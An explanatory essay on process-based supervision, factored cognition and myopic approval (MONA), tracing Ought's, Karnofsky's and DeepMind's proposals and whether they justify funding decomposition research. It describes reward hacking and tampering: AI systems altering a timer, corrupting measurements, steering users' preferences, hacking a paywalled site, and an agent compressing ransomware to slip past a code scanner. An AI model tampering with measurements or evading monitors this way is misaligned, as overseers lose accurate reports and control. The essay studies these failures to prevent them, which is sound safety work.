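# Process-based supervision as a reason to fund factored-cognition research

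## What are process-based supervision and factored cognition?

Process-based supervision trains AI systems on judgements of the steps they take. People, or models that stand in for people, judge whether a step is good, and training makes good steps more likely. Outcome-based supervision, the more common method, scores only the final result and strengthens whatever steps happened to produce a high score. Factored cognition is the idea of solving a hard task through many small subtasks, each of which a person can do and check without knowing the whole task.

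Ought, a small non-profit research group, brought the two ideas together. It was studying factored cognition by 2018, and in 2022 it explained that work as an effort to make process-based systems practical before outcome-based ones became too entrenched to replace. Other researchers have since used "process-based supervision" or similar terms for proposals quite different from Ought's.

### One question, two ways to train

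*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an April 2022 Ought post by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, shows what a process looks like using the example of someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help or hurt them.

An outcome-based developer would train one neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values) to turn questions into answers. Each answer gets a score, and training adjusts the values to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody specifies how the network gets from the question to the answer. Ideally the score would reflect whether people who took the advice became healthier, but that takes months to find out, and health depends on much besides iron. The developer would probably settle for a substitute, such as users' ratings of the answer.

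Stuhlmüller and Byun's process starts by specifying what kind of iron, which supplement and what benefit the question is about, and what finding would settle the decision. The searcher then looks for candidate papers and keeps only those that meet every criterion. A paper must address this question or a closely related one, in people similar to the one asking. It must be a randomised controlled trial, or a meta-analysis that pools several such trials. Its risk of bias must be tolerable, and it must be free of glaring criticisms. If any papers remain, the last step is to write a summary that explains the evidence in them. Otherwise, the searcher loosens the question and searches again.

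Ought calls this "far from a great process", but it lets a reader who distrusts the answer find which study should have been excluded and which question should have excluded it. Turning such a process into a trained system means training separate networks for its different jobs. One writes search queries, another extracts relevant passages from the results, and another shortens long answers. Each learns from human demonstrations of its own job or from feedback on it, not from whether people liked the final answer.

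People already trust many conclusions because they trust the steps used to reach them. Archaeologists date the earliest stone tools from the sediment around them, and they date the sediment from iron-bearing minerals that preserve the state of the earth's magnetic field from when it formed. No one can check the result by watching the tools being made.

Most real systems fall between the two methods. Ought gives the example of WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web. A developer could keep the chain of separate jobs but train the query-writing part, by trial and error, to write queries that lead to highly rated final answers. That part would then be supervised using results, while the other parts would still be supervised using judgements of their own work.

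### End-to-end training and reward hacking

End-to-end training adjusts all parts of a system together to improve one overall score, so a part may not do what its description suggests. MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi, contains three networks: one turns observations into an internal state, one predicts how an action changes that state, and one predicts which moves are promising. The second network is nominally a model of the game, but training adjusts all three jointly for reward and for consistency with one another, so the internal state need not resemble anything a person would recognise as a board position.

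The same could happen to the iron-supplement system. If engineers tuned its separate parts jointly on user ratings, the part that screens studies for bias might drift towards selecting studies that make cheerful summaries. It would keep its old label, but an engineer who inspected it alone would no longer know what it was for.

Every system built from neural networks relies on some end-to-end training, because training adjusts all of a network's layers to make the whole network work well. In a public Q&A in August 2022, Ought said that it did not expect to avoid end-to-end training fully ("it's ML's magic juice, after all") but thought that even a small reduction would help.

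Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not want. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, gives the example of a system whose code quietly corrupts the development environment so that the program seems to perform better than it does. If the supervisor misses this and the score goes up, training reinforces both the trick and a tendency to find tricks that supervisors miss. Ought argues that training a system on its steps is safer because the system then has no outcome measure to game.

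### Splitting a question until a stranger can answer it

Training on steps requires steps that somebody can judge, and factored cognition provides them by splitting a question into smaller ones. Asked for an example in its 2022 session, Ought used a question that researchers often ask about a medical paper: "Was this a double-blind study?" In such a study, neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting the real treatment, so the question splits into one about the participants and one about the researchers.

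The half about participants splits into two questions: did the study use a placebo, and did people know whether they were in the placebo group? To answer the first, one finds the paragraphs that deal with placebos and asks of each, "Does this paragraph state there was a placebo?" Someone who has never heard of iron deficiency and doesn't know why the question came up can read one paragraph and answer. A small model can attempt it too, and Ought imagined it returning a confidence level along with the phrases it relied on. A supervisor can check those phrases in seconds.

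This tree would fit naturally under the iron-supplement review's screening step, which involves judging how good each study is. A person doesn't have to draw every branch in advance, because deciding how to split a question is another subtask that a system could do as it goes.

Ought's earlier work on the idea used people in place of models. In a talk that Ought (2018) published, Stuhlmüller describes a "cognitive workspace", a screen with one question and a scratchpad, where a person can answer the question or pass sub-questions to other people, who each have their own workspace. A budget limits how large the tree of questions can grow. Each person might get 15 minutes, and from other workspaces sees only the question handed down and the answers handed back. The design keeps people isolated and their time short so that no one can build up a hidden understanding, and all the reasoning that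 matters has to pass through messages that others can read.

Plain messages would severely limit how much information people could share, since nobody can type a whole book into a question about its plot. So messages may contain pointers, which are references to larger objects that a person can open piece by piece.

Stuhlmüller defined factored cognition as the research question of whether, and how, people can break complex thinking into small, meaningful pieces. It is not itself a safety method, as he said in notes on the talk. Even if people can do this, someone still has to say how to train a safe system from the pieces. Process-based supervision was Ought's 2022 answer to that problem.

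### Ought, Elicit and the debt to amplification

By August 2022 Ought had ten people, about half of them in the San Francisco Bay Area, and called itself an applied AI lab. Its main product was Elicit, an AI research assistant then used mostly to review empirical literature. Elicit searched a database of academic papers and extracted answers from them. Ought presented Elicit as a working implementation of factored cognition and counted around 10,000 monthly users.

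The underlying idea is older than the product and came largely from Paul Christiano, who had run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.) Christiano was a board member of Ought, according to the 2018 talk and Filan's (2021) introduction to a podcast interview with him. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that supported Ought when it was new, described Ought's planned research as work on "deliberation and amplification".

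Amplification is Christiano's term for letting someone who answers questions hand sub-questions to copies of themselves. The group can answer harder questions than the individual could. If the copies can delegate too, the result is a tree of helpers, which Stuhlmüller called "essentially identical" to his tree of workspaces.

A full tree quickly becomes too large to run. If every workspace asks two sub-questions, a tree of *n* levels needs on the order of 2ⁿ workspaces. Twenty levels means about a million workspaces at the bottom alone, which at 15 minutes each would take about thirty years of work around the clock. Christiano proposed alternating amplification with distillation, which means training a fast model to imitate the answers of the whole slow group. Copies of the fast model then form a new small tree, which is distilled in turn, and the process repeats. After *n* rounds, if each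 distillation is faithful, a fast model approximates a computation that would have taken 2ⁿ steps to run in full.

A distilled model copies the tree's answers but not the reasoning inside the tree, which is far too large to copy. Stuhlmüller concedes in his notes that his talk conflated training a system to take steps an expert would approve with training a network to reproduce what a tree of experts concludes. The 2022 post suggests distilling each small sub-question into its own network and keeping these networks separate when the system runs, rather than using one large distilled network.

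### Three proposals under one name

Ought's 2022 post credits most of its new ideas to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, a DeepMind researcher who also worked on scoring the written reasoning of language models. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, cited Ought's post for his own version and said he got the idea mainly from Christiano. So the three proposals have common sources, which may be why they share a name. They differ over what a "step" is and how much may happen inside one.

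**Decomposed systems**, Ought's version, consist of separately trained parts, each with a role that people understand. During training, people judge each part on how well it does its own job, such as whether a search query is sensible or an extract relevant, without reference to the system's final answer. They do this by demonstrating the subtask or rating attempts at it, and models that imitate them may take over some of the work. Each part is still a neural network, but Ought wants to limit unseen computation by using small models and short tasks, with little passing between parts that a person could not read. The post gives no numerical limit.

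In machine-learning papers, process-based supervision usually means **step-level reward**. A single language model writes out its reasoning (its chain of thought) before it answers, and each step gets a score once it is written. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues contrasted supervising the final result with supervising the reasoning itself. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* draws the same contrast, with feedback on each step of the chain. Human labellers score the steps first. Their labels can then train a process reward model, which predicts whether a step is good and supplies scores in bulk.

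Under this scheme, a solution can earn credit for sound steps even when its answer is wrong, as in a labelling screen reproduced by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. A solution with two arithmetic slips that cancel out would pass if judged only on its answer but fail if judged on its steps. The method scores the written text, without limiting the size of the model or what it computes between one line and the next. A good score doesn't establish what researchers call faithfulness, the degree to which the text reflects what really produced the answer.

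**Myopic approval** is Karnofsky's version. An overseer rewards the system's proposed action according to how good it looks in advance, never according to how it turns out. In Karnofsky's formulation, the training task is to produce a plan for X that looks good to humans, not to accomplish X. *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, a page that gathers his forum comments, adds a procedure. Most of the time, the system carries out its next step and learns nothing from it. Occasionally, at random, the overseer, who may be a person with AI help, stops the system, has it generate some alternative next steps, examines its reasoning, and trains it towards the alternative that seems best.

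Process-based supervision allows a great deal of unseen computation before a proposal, which confused at least one careful reader. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, reports that he needed many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread to work out what Karnofsky meant. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had assumed that the method must include an unstated limit on the hidden computation between printed steps. Otherwise, he thought, calling it "process-based" was close to a trick, because each printed step is itself the outcome of an unseen process. He asked Karnofsky how many steps it would count as if he sat on his couch for an hour and then wrote down a plan.

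Byrnes eventually concluded that Karnofsky's version sets no such limit. A system may brainstorm for five hours with no human insight into what it is doing, then propose sending an email, and still qualify, provided it had no internet access or human contact during those hours. The overseer judges the email before it is sent, and the training signal reaches back only to the end of the previous step. Byrnes thought that Ought's version, by contrast, centred on restricting the complexity of the hidden computation. He remarks that if a system can do only a little hidden thinking per step, he no longer worries about secret plots but doubts that it can do much useful work. Such a loss is usually called an alignment tax, meaning the capability, time or money given up by choosing a safer method.

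Karnofsky disputed Byrnes's view that "boxing", meaning cutting the system off from the outside world while it thinks, is one of the essential ingredients, insisting that the idea was "not at all about boxing". Byrnes replied with an example in which a system with free internet access has to design a cheaper laser sensor. It hacks into a website to read a paywalled textbook on cutting manufacturing costs, and so proposes a better first step. The overseer sees only the proposal and rewards it, which also reinforces the hacking. Karnofsky answered that the restriction could apply only during an audit, when the system would have to generate its alternatives without a browser or other tools. Its ordinary work would stay unrestricted. The difference looks real in engineering but fairly small in principle, because both accounts require that the computation being rewarded cannot interact with the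 outside world while it runs.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave the approach a new name, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), and tested it in a set of experiments. The optimisation is myopic because training never strengthens a step for what it led to later, but the overseer may think as far ahead as they like when judging the step. Byrnes regards MONA as a later name for the idea Karnofsky had explained to him.

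A system can satisfy one of these definitions and fail the other two.

| System | Decomposed system? | Step-level reward? | Myopic approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes unseen for five hours, cut off from the world, then proposes an email that an overseer rates before it is sent | No | No | Yes |
| Searches, extracts and summarises with small networks, each trained on human feedback about its own job | Yes | No | Yes, if no rating waits for results |
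| One large model that gets a score for each line of written reasoning, where scores for later lines also strengthen earlier ones | No | Yes | No |

The large model in the bottom row fails myopic approval because the reward for a later line also reinforces earlier ones. Even if people approved every line on its merits, the model can learn to write a line two that sets up an easy line nine, since a good score on line nine also reinforces line two.

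## Why might rewarding steps instead of results make a system safer?

The safety case for process-based supervision concerns what training reinforces. Ought made the case for decomposed systems, and most of it applies to myopic approval too. It applies to step-level reward only if the score for a later step cannot strengthen an earlier one. In outline, the argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can write down the long-term goals that an AI system should serve, so developers score a proxy, meaning something measurable that usually goes along with the goal.
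2. Strong optimisation finds whatever raises the proxy most cheaply, and sometimes that will be interfering with the measurement.
3. If training never scores results, it puts no pressure on the system to interfere with them.
4. If people understand the role of every part, the system has less room for optimisation that nobody can see.

### Proxies and tampering

Ought gives "don't cause side-effects we wouldn't like if we understood them" as an example of a goal that nobody can specify, and no instrument measures it. A company can measure its returns or its customers' ratings, but neither fully separates what is good from what seems good. This difference matters little with a weak system, because doing the job is usually the easiest way for it to score well. Ought worries about later systems that could compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution more easily than they could do the job.

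A system can tamper with people's preferences as well as with sensors. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction, which gradually steers them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The score goes up even though the users report their satisfaction honestly. Developers could watch for this and penalise it, but they can only penalise tampering that somebody detects, and it is hard to see how anyone would establish that a system had changed what its users want.

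Rewarding steps instead of results matters little for safety where the score captures the goal. In AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, top players took the program's "Move 37" for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the move was good because Go has a perfectly specified reward. When the reward is flawed, overseers may not be able to tell whether a strategy that nobody understands is a discovery or an exploit. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend outcome-based feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process-based feedback elsewhere. They add that mathematics is unusually forgiving, since a wrong line of working normally spoils the answer, whereas manipulating a user can improve the user's rating. This makes experiments on maths problems a poor test of whether scoring steps prevents tampering.

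Ought calls its alternative "safety by construction", meaning that people would trust a system because of how it was built rather than its record of good results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Similarly, the designers of a decomposed system would have an argument for why each part will fulfil its role. They could use systems whose behaviour they already understood to build and check other parts. Ought's claim is weaker than its slogan suggests, since it says only that people "may be able to avoid" the failure.

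OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) calls process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards an aligned chain of thought, and cites Ought's post in support. But OpenAI's method rewards individual steps of written reasoning, while Ought's argument was about systems made of separate parts. Ought's own *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) keeps the condition that the steps run "without end-to-end optimization", which OpenAI's wording omits. Whether the safety claim holds without that condition depends on how the scores are used in training.

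### What each method reinforces

Suppose a system takes *n* actions in a run. For each action *t*, let gₜ be the gradient of the action's log-probability, which is the direction to move the network's adjustable values to make that action more likely in the same situation. Let α be the learning rate, a small number that scales each adjustment, and let Δₜ be the adjustment that training makes because of action *t*.

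With outcome reward, the simplest training rule multiplies every gₜ by the same final score, R:

Δₜ = α · R · gₜ

Training reinforces every action in a high-scoring run equally, whether it helped, did nothing or corrupted the measurement. Developers often subtract an average score from R first, so that training makes actions in above-average runs more likely and those in below-average runs less likely.

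With myopic approval, each action has its own multiplier:

Δₜ = α · Aₜ · gₜ

Here Aₜ is the overseer's judgement of action *t*, made before the system carries it out. The formula includes neither the final score nor the approval of any later action. If an action would corrupt a measurement an hour later, the corrupted reading cannot change Δₜ. As Uesato and colleagues acknowledge, the assistant can still shift its users' preferences. But the shift adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it, so training does not select for it.

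Farquhar and colleagues divide Aₜ, which carries the overseer's foresight, into an immediate reward and the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for reward) replaces that estimate with the reward the system can actually expect to collect later. The system therefore learns any plan that leads to high reward, whereas under myopic approval it learns plans whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

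Farquhar and colleagues also prove this with a diagram of causes and effects. A system has an incentive to control some quantity if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to something that determines its reward. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such chains run through every later situation to every later reward, whereas under myopic approval they stop at the current step. They still pass through the overseer's judgement, so the system has an incentive to make a bad action look good.

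Removing the incentive for a behaviour also doesn't guarantee that the behaviour won't occur. The first step of a long exploit may happen to look good in its own right, and the system may then stumble into the rest. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small decision problem in which looking one step ahead leads by luck to the best possible total, 91, while looking two steps ahead leads to −91. Such cases prevent a simple proof that short-sighted training excludes any given class of exploit. Farquhar and colleagues still think that finding an exploit by accident is much less dangerous than optimising for one, which seems right when exploits are rare and need several coordinated moves.

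### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a system has to make a program run faster. It can do this honestly by rewriting a slow routine, or it can alter the timer that measures the program's speed. Rewriting the routine scores 0.70 on the measured result, and altering the timer scores 0.95. An overseer who reads the proposals in advance gives the rewrite 0.80 and the timer change 0.10, if the timer change is visible.

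| Proposed action | Score on the result | Approval when the overseer recognises the alteration | Approval when the overseer does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the slow routine | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Alter the timer | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Action that training favours | Alter the timer | Rewrite the routine | Alter the timer |

If the system tries both actions equally often, the average outcome reward is 0.825. The alteration earns 0.125 more than that average and the rewrite 0.125 less, so training favors the alteration. With myopic approval and a visible alteration, the average approval is 0.45. The rewrite then earns 0.35 more than average and the alteration 0.35 less, so training favors the rewrite.

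Now suppose the system describes the alteration as a correction to a faulty timer, and the overseer believes it and approves at 0.85. Training favours the alteration again. The incentive is only a fifth as strong as under outcome reward (0.025 against 0.125), but with enough training the system still learns to tamper, even though its reward never depended on results.

Outcome reward favors altering the timer unless somebody notices the change and lowers its score, whereas myopic approval favors it only if it looks better to the overseer than the honest step. An overseer who sees no point in altering the timer and gives that step 0.40 is therefore protected without suspecting anything. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent, trained to make money, that discovers ransomware and then meets a scanner that checks outgoing code. Ordinary reinforcement learning could teach the agent to compress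 the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. Myopic approval would not favor compression, because an overseer judging in advance, even one who has never thought about scanners, has no reason to prefer compressed code.

### Adding up the scores for steps

Developers who use step-level reward often give a score to every step and then train the system to maximise the total. An action's multiplier then includes its own score and all the scores that follow:

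Δₜ = α · (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ) · gₜ

Suppose the speed-up task takes two steps, again with invented numbers. On the ordinary route, the system first identifies the slow routine and then rewrites it. The overseer rates each step 0.80, for a total of 1.60. On the other route, the system first moves the timing code into a settings file, which the overseer judges harmless but unnecessary and rates 0.75. A small edit to that file can then alter the timer while looking like an elegant improvement, and the overseer rates this step 0.95, for a total of 1.70.

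Training on totals therefore favours moving the timing code. Myopic approval discourages the move, which scores 0.75 at the first step against 0.80 for the alternative. If the timing code did end up in the settings file, however, the misleading edit would still score higher at the second step under either method. Every score in this example is a person's judgement of a single step, so a developer could fairly describe both schemes as supervising the process, but only the summed version teaches the system to take steps that set up later approval. Farquhar and colleagues argue more generally that such training rewards a process that both looks good and leads to a high outcome reward, and in their experiments it produced two-step exploits.

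Many training methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor, γ, so that the multiplier becomes rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ and so on. Myopic approval sets γ to zero. A small γ can still be unsafe. With the numbers above, moving the timing code gets the larger multiplier whenever γ is greater than one third.

Step-level reward can avoid the problem if developers stop later results from affecting the reward for earlier steps. Uesato and colleagues did this in one of their maths experiments by treating each step as a separate episode. The model generated 96 candidates for the next line, a process reward model selected the one it rated highest, and the solution continued from there. The selection of each line therefore never depended on how well later lines turned out.

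Other researchers want step rewards to agree with results. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) works out when maximising the sum of step rewards leads to the same actions as maximising the final outcome. It recommends potential-based shaping, a known technique that adds intermediate rewards without changing which actions are best for the outcome. This helps if the outcome measure is sound. But if altering the timer is the best way to raise the measured outcome, it is still the best action under these rewards. "Step-level reward" covers schemes with opposite implications for tampering, so a safety claim about one of them has to specify how far back each score is credited to earlier steps.

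### Why the judgement has to come first

Even with γ at zero, an action can corrupt its own score if the score arrives afterwards. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) models this by adding a corruption term to the overseer's true approval. Suppose the overseer gives the timer alteration 0.10, but carrying it out also adds 0.80 to the approval the computer records. The recorded approval is then 0.90 for tampering and 0.80 for honest work, so the system learns to tamper without planning ahead.

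Having the system describe each action and get a rating before acting is the obvious remedy, but it would require a person to be available at every step. The 2020 paper proposes drawing two actions independently from the system's current policy. The system carries out one, asks the overseer to rate the other, and trains only on that rating. If tampering shifts all recorded ratings in a given situation by the same amount, the shift cancels out on average and gives the tampering action no advantage. The proof depends on that assumption, and the paper acknowledges that many realistic forms of tampering violate it.

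Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples and the distance between two movable blocks records its feedback. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning moved the blocks in 78% of episodes. Agents trained on myopic approval of the action they had just taken did so in 18% or 26%, depending on the learning algorithm. They moved the blocks when they passed them on the way to the apples, but did not go out of their way to create opportunities to do so. When the approval was for a separately sampled action instead of the one taken, the rates fell to 6% and 12%. The lower rate matches that of an agent whose training feedback did not depend on the blocks, and which therefore had nothing to gain by moving them.

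This is good evidence that, in agents other than language models, short-sighted training removes much of the incentive to tamper. It doesn't show how well the method works with fallible overseers, because the approval came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. That network was a far better judge than a person reading unfamiliar plans would be.

The overseer's judgement also has to be independent of the result. Farquhar and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they keep. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the job personally. In a less restrictive option, which they expect will often be right, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the system continues the work. In the least safe, the overseer lets the whole plan play out and returns the final reward as "approval", which recreates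 ordinary reinforcement learning. An overseer who tried the altered timer on a copy of the program, saw 0.95 and approved at 0.95 would be doing the same thing on a small scale.

Relying on a forecast can also reintroduce the proxy. If the overseer consulted a prediction market that paid out on the measured speed, traders who spotted the altered timer would bet on a high score, and the overseer might approve the step without knowing why they were so confident. The overseer therefore has to judge whether the step is a good way to do the job, rather than how well it will score.

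### Small parts and hidden plans

Myopic approval concerns what training reinforces, but a system may acquire dangerous aims in other ways. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, separates two dangers. In the first, a system makes small, unnoticed grabs for money, influence or computing power, and training strengthens the habit because its scores improve. He agrees that myopic approval deals with this. In the second, the system behaves well throughout training but turns on people later, because it has learned an aim that only looked like the intended one. He thinks myopic approval does little about that danger. A system that predicts its overseer well will probably learn to forecast real consequences, since overseers care about them, and it may come to pursue some of those consequences for their own sake. Karnofsky considers this noticeably less likely than trouble from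 rewarding unintended outcomes, though both he and Byrnes are judging systems that nobody has built.

Ought's second argument addresses this danger and applies only to decomposed systems. The danger is known as an inner alignment failure, in which a model learns a different aim from the one its developers tried to train. Ought thinks such failures are most likely when a model can hide extensive knowledge, comparable to whole new branches of science that people cannot follow. A few hidden facts are much less worrying. A part with limited computation and memory has less capacity to build up such knowledge or to carry a plan from one task to the next.

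In its 2022 question-and-answer session, Ought called this approach "interpretability-by-construction". Researchers usually train a large network and then try to work out what it has learned, whereas Ought would combine small models that people already know to be doing the right thing. It is also easier to collect a lot of feedback on a small, well-specified question, such as whether a paragraph mentions a placebo, than on whether a literature review is wise. Deliberately attacking a model to find its mistakes is easier too when its task is this small.

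Byrnes cannot say how small a step must be before he would stop worrying about it, and Ought sets no limit either. He is open to the idea that a language model cannot plot during the computation it does before producing one character. An hour of private brainstorming with a large scratchpad worries him more than one pass through GPT-4, which worries him more than one pass through the older and smaller GPT-2. The argument therefore supports reducing hidden computation more than it supports any specific limit on it.

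People may also understand each part of a system without understanding the whole. A participant in the Ought session worried that a collection of models might be very effective at something its users had not intended. A commenter on Ought's original post doubted that processes become easier to reason about as they grow. The commenter expected a system optimised for one known outcome to be easier to predict than an equally capable program with thousands of hand-written lines, and suggested spending scarce human supervision on specifying the outcome better. This seems a fair challenge to "safety by construction", because checking that each part does its job doesn't show that the parts combine to produce the right result. That requires a separate argument.

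Ought accepts that some end-to-end training will remain, but thinks the world is "likely in good shape" if, around the time AI becomes powerful enough to transform society, most systems are largely process-based, with small amounts of outcome-based optimisation. In one of its examples, a search engine judges trustworthiness through separate questions, such as whether an author is an expert, and uses visitors' ratings only to decide how much weight each answer gets. Because the ratings adjust a few weights with known meanings, the system has little room to learn an elaborate way to game the ratings.

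A small amount of outcome training is less reassuring when it is applied to a capable part of the system. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, because the behaviour that survives is whatever the monitor misses. A query-writing model tuned on users' ratings could learn something its overseers would not recognise, even if no other part were tuned that way. So the safety of a mixed system probably depends less on how much of its training is based on outcomes than on which parts receive that training and how much they could learn from it.

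### What the evidence has to support

For the argument to work outside an illustration, evidence would have to support several claims:

- More capable systems do exploit imperfect measures of results, and monitoring with penalties does not catch enough of it.
- People can divide difficult, long-running work into steps that an overseer can judge without waiting for the result. All three versions need this, and decomposed systems need the steps to be small.
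- Overseers rate harmful steps below honest ones, even after training has pushed the system to make its proposals look good.
- A part's assigned role, or a model's written reasoning, reflects the computation that produced the output. Decomposed systems and step-level reward rely on this much more than myopic approval does.
- Parts small enough to limit hidden planning can still do useful work, and arguments about the parts extend to the whole system.
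- Systems trained on steps perform well enough that developers do not keep adding outcome training until it dominates.

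## Why does that argument call for funding research on decomposition?

Even if rewarding steps is safer than rewarding results, that alone doesn't justify funding research on dividing tasks, because developers might already know how to divide them or might ignore the findings. Ought also had to argue that nobody yet knew how to divide tasks well, that developers would eventually want a method for doing so, and that the method would take too long to develop if work started only then.

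### The missing piece

Ought described the "fundamental problem" in building a process-based system as reducing long tasks to short, independently meaningful ones. Once the short tasks exist, the rest is fairly ordinary machine learning. A supervisor can easily say whether a paragraph mentions a placebo. But a question about the effects of a vaccine over several decades doesn't come with a list of such paragraphs, and until somebody produces that list, the supervisor can check little except the final answer.

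This premise matters most for decomposed systems. Step-level reward uses reasoning steps that the model already writes out, so a funder who cared only about that version would have more reason to pay for labels or better process reward models. Myopic approval requires proposals that an overseer can judge, but a single proposal may be large, and money spent on helping overseers could do as much good as money spent on making the steps smaller.

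Ought's experience suggests how little anyone knew about decomposing reasoning. In Ought's *AMA*, an August 2022 question-and-answer session, staff recalled that choosing a task for their first factored-cognition experiments felt about as hard as choosing the mechanism. They could have divided up reasoning about essays, school-test questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether the mechanism didn't work or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. A commenter on the April 2022 post worried that nobody had laid out the right processes for models to follow. This lack of knowledge is a reason to do the research, but also to doubt that it will succeed.

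Ought expected that if early advanced AI systems caused trouble, people would see that supervising the process would have been better. They would then probably switch to process-based systems for the most important and high-stakes uses, if such systems were a realistic option by then. A funder could therefore reasonably support the method even though few developers wanted it yet.

The trouble may not show so clearly that a switch is needed. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) describes a slow decline in which AI systems get better at pursuing measurable goals, people get richer for a while, and informed observers disagree about whether things are going well. He also thinks society may not respond to more dangerous AI behaviour until it gets a clear warning, and that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them. But he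 expects any response to be expensive if no good technical solution exists, which is a reason to have one ready. His account is a stronger reason to prepare for a switch than to expect one.

Ought also hoped that others would copy its approach out of self-interest, so that adoption wouldn't depend on alarm. In the 2022 session it said that the field lacked "safety attractors", meaning approaches that are safer than the current ones and can also compete with them. Elicit was meant to show that such an approach could exist. In a forum comment, Stuhlmüller said the safety benefit depends on decomposition keeping pace with end-to-end training as systems become more powerful.

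The research has to meet a different standard on each route. After a disaster, a government might accept a slower or somewhat less capable tool, but a company acting from self-interest would want one at least as good as what it already had. A funder who expects the government route can tolerate a larger alignment tax.

### Two attractors

Ought's case for urgency rests on the idea of an attractor, a state that a system tends to move towards and that is hard to leave. Ought thought that outcome-based and process-based systems might both be attractors, but that the outcome-based one was much stronger.

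Even after dividing a task sensibly, a developer is tempted to train on outcomes because tuning all the parts together can still raise the overall score. According to Ought, "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any single metric. But the parts then drift away from the jobs they were named for, as the screening part of the iron-supplement system might.

Going back would also be hard. Suppose users rate the iron-supplement system 80 out of 100 when its parts are trained separately and 84 after joint tuning. During that tuning, the summariser adapts to the studies that the altered screener selects, so putting the original screener back might lower the rating to 75. That would be a drop of 9 points, whereas the developer would have given up only 4 by never tuning the parts jointly.

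Ought's account of how a process-based system might sustain itself goes as follows:

1. One part of the system suggests an action and gives reasons for it. The suggestion might be to change some weights because the change improves overall results, even though it makes the system less modular.
2. Another part, which looks for errors before they matter, examines the suggestion and weighs its costs and benefits.
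3. This evaluator rejects the change because it would break a rule that every component must have a clear role that makes sense without reference to the global objective.

Ought itself thought that this made the second basin look "a lot more narrow". The mechanism works only within an individual system, so it doesn't stop a competitor from building a jointly tuned one or the owner from replacing the system. It also assumes a fairly sharp line between parts that have a clear role and parts that don't. That line can be blurred, as in Ought's search-engine example, where visitors' ratings set a few weights. An evaluator would have to accept a handful of such weights and reject a larger number, and it isn't obvious where the cutoff should be.

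A commenter on the post made a more basic objection, asking why the people who maintain a system would add the rule when any real deployment would put them under strong pressure to optimise the whole system for the outcome metric. The commenter seems right to me about the limits of the mechanism, which explains how a system's owners could keep it modular but not why they would want to.

The commenter suggested that modular systems could outcompete others by being cheaper. Someone building a robotic arm could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, or join a general-purpose vision network to a general-purpose action network, with a shared way of representing objects in between. If training the general vision network costs 100 units and fifty products use it, each product's share is 2 units. The commenter expected the modular arm to be much cheaper for this reason,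 at least while training costs more than running the finished networks. Something similar was already true of language models in 2022, when few organisations outside the largest trained their own from scratch.

Reuse gives owners a better reason to keep parts separate, but it protects less than Ought wanted. It preserves the connection between two networks without making either one small or understandable. A general vision network may itself have had a great deal of end-to-end training, and a customer can still tune the joined pair for results. The commenter was unsure whether fine-tuned language models, which developers adapt from a shared general model, have the safety profile of process-based or outcome-based systems.

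Experience with other modular technologies supports both sides. Yoo (2016), a law review article applying modularity theory to the internet, observes that modular systems can resist technological change, which is roughly what Ought hoped for. It also argues that designers inevitably trade off generality against low cost. A shared component can therefore be easy to reuse but still a worse choice than a specialised design in a product where performance or running costs matter most.

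Owners may have another private reason to care about process. A reply to Ought's post points out that a system optimised only for results on its training examples may misbehave when conditions change, which would worry its maintainers even if they did not care about wider risks. But they might respond by testing more widely, without dividing the system up.

In April 2022, Ought thought process-based systems were ahead, because most of the world's software used little machine learning and used it for small, fairly interpretable jobs such as ranking. But computer vision and language processing had both moved from structured systems to end-to-end ones, and nobody knew how to make the structured versions competitive on standard benchmarks. Ought also thought that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on steps, and that both preferred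 outcome-based methods in their research even where these worked worse. Impressive results from process-based feedback might change that preference, and laws on algorithmic transparency might help.

In its April 2022 strategy account, Ought concluded that it was "crucial to push toward process-based training now" and added that alignment researchers had given the approach surprisingly little explicit attention. That October, a forum user asked, in a question titled *how easy is it to supervise processes vs outcomes*, whether people should "massively" fund attempts at process supervision in the hope that it is an attractor.

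The attractor argument gives only qualified support for funding research on decomposition. The stronger the pull of end-to-end training, the more it matters to act before developers settle on it, but the more likely they are to abandon a modular design later. Ought answered that process-based systems need not be a perfect attractor, because they only have to remain common until AI transforms society. Funders would then be paying to delay the drift towards outcome-based systems, and the value of the delay would depend on when that transformation comes.

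### Tasks with no usable results

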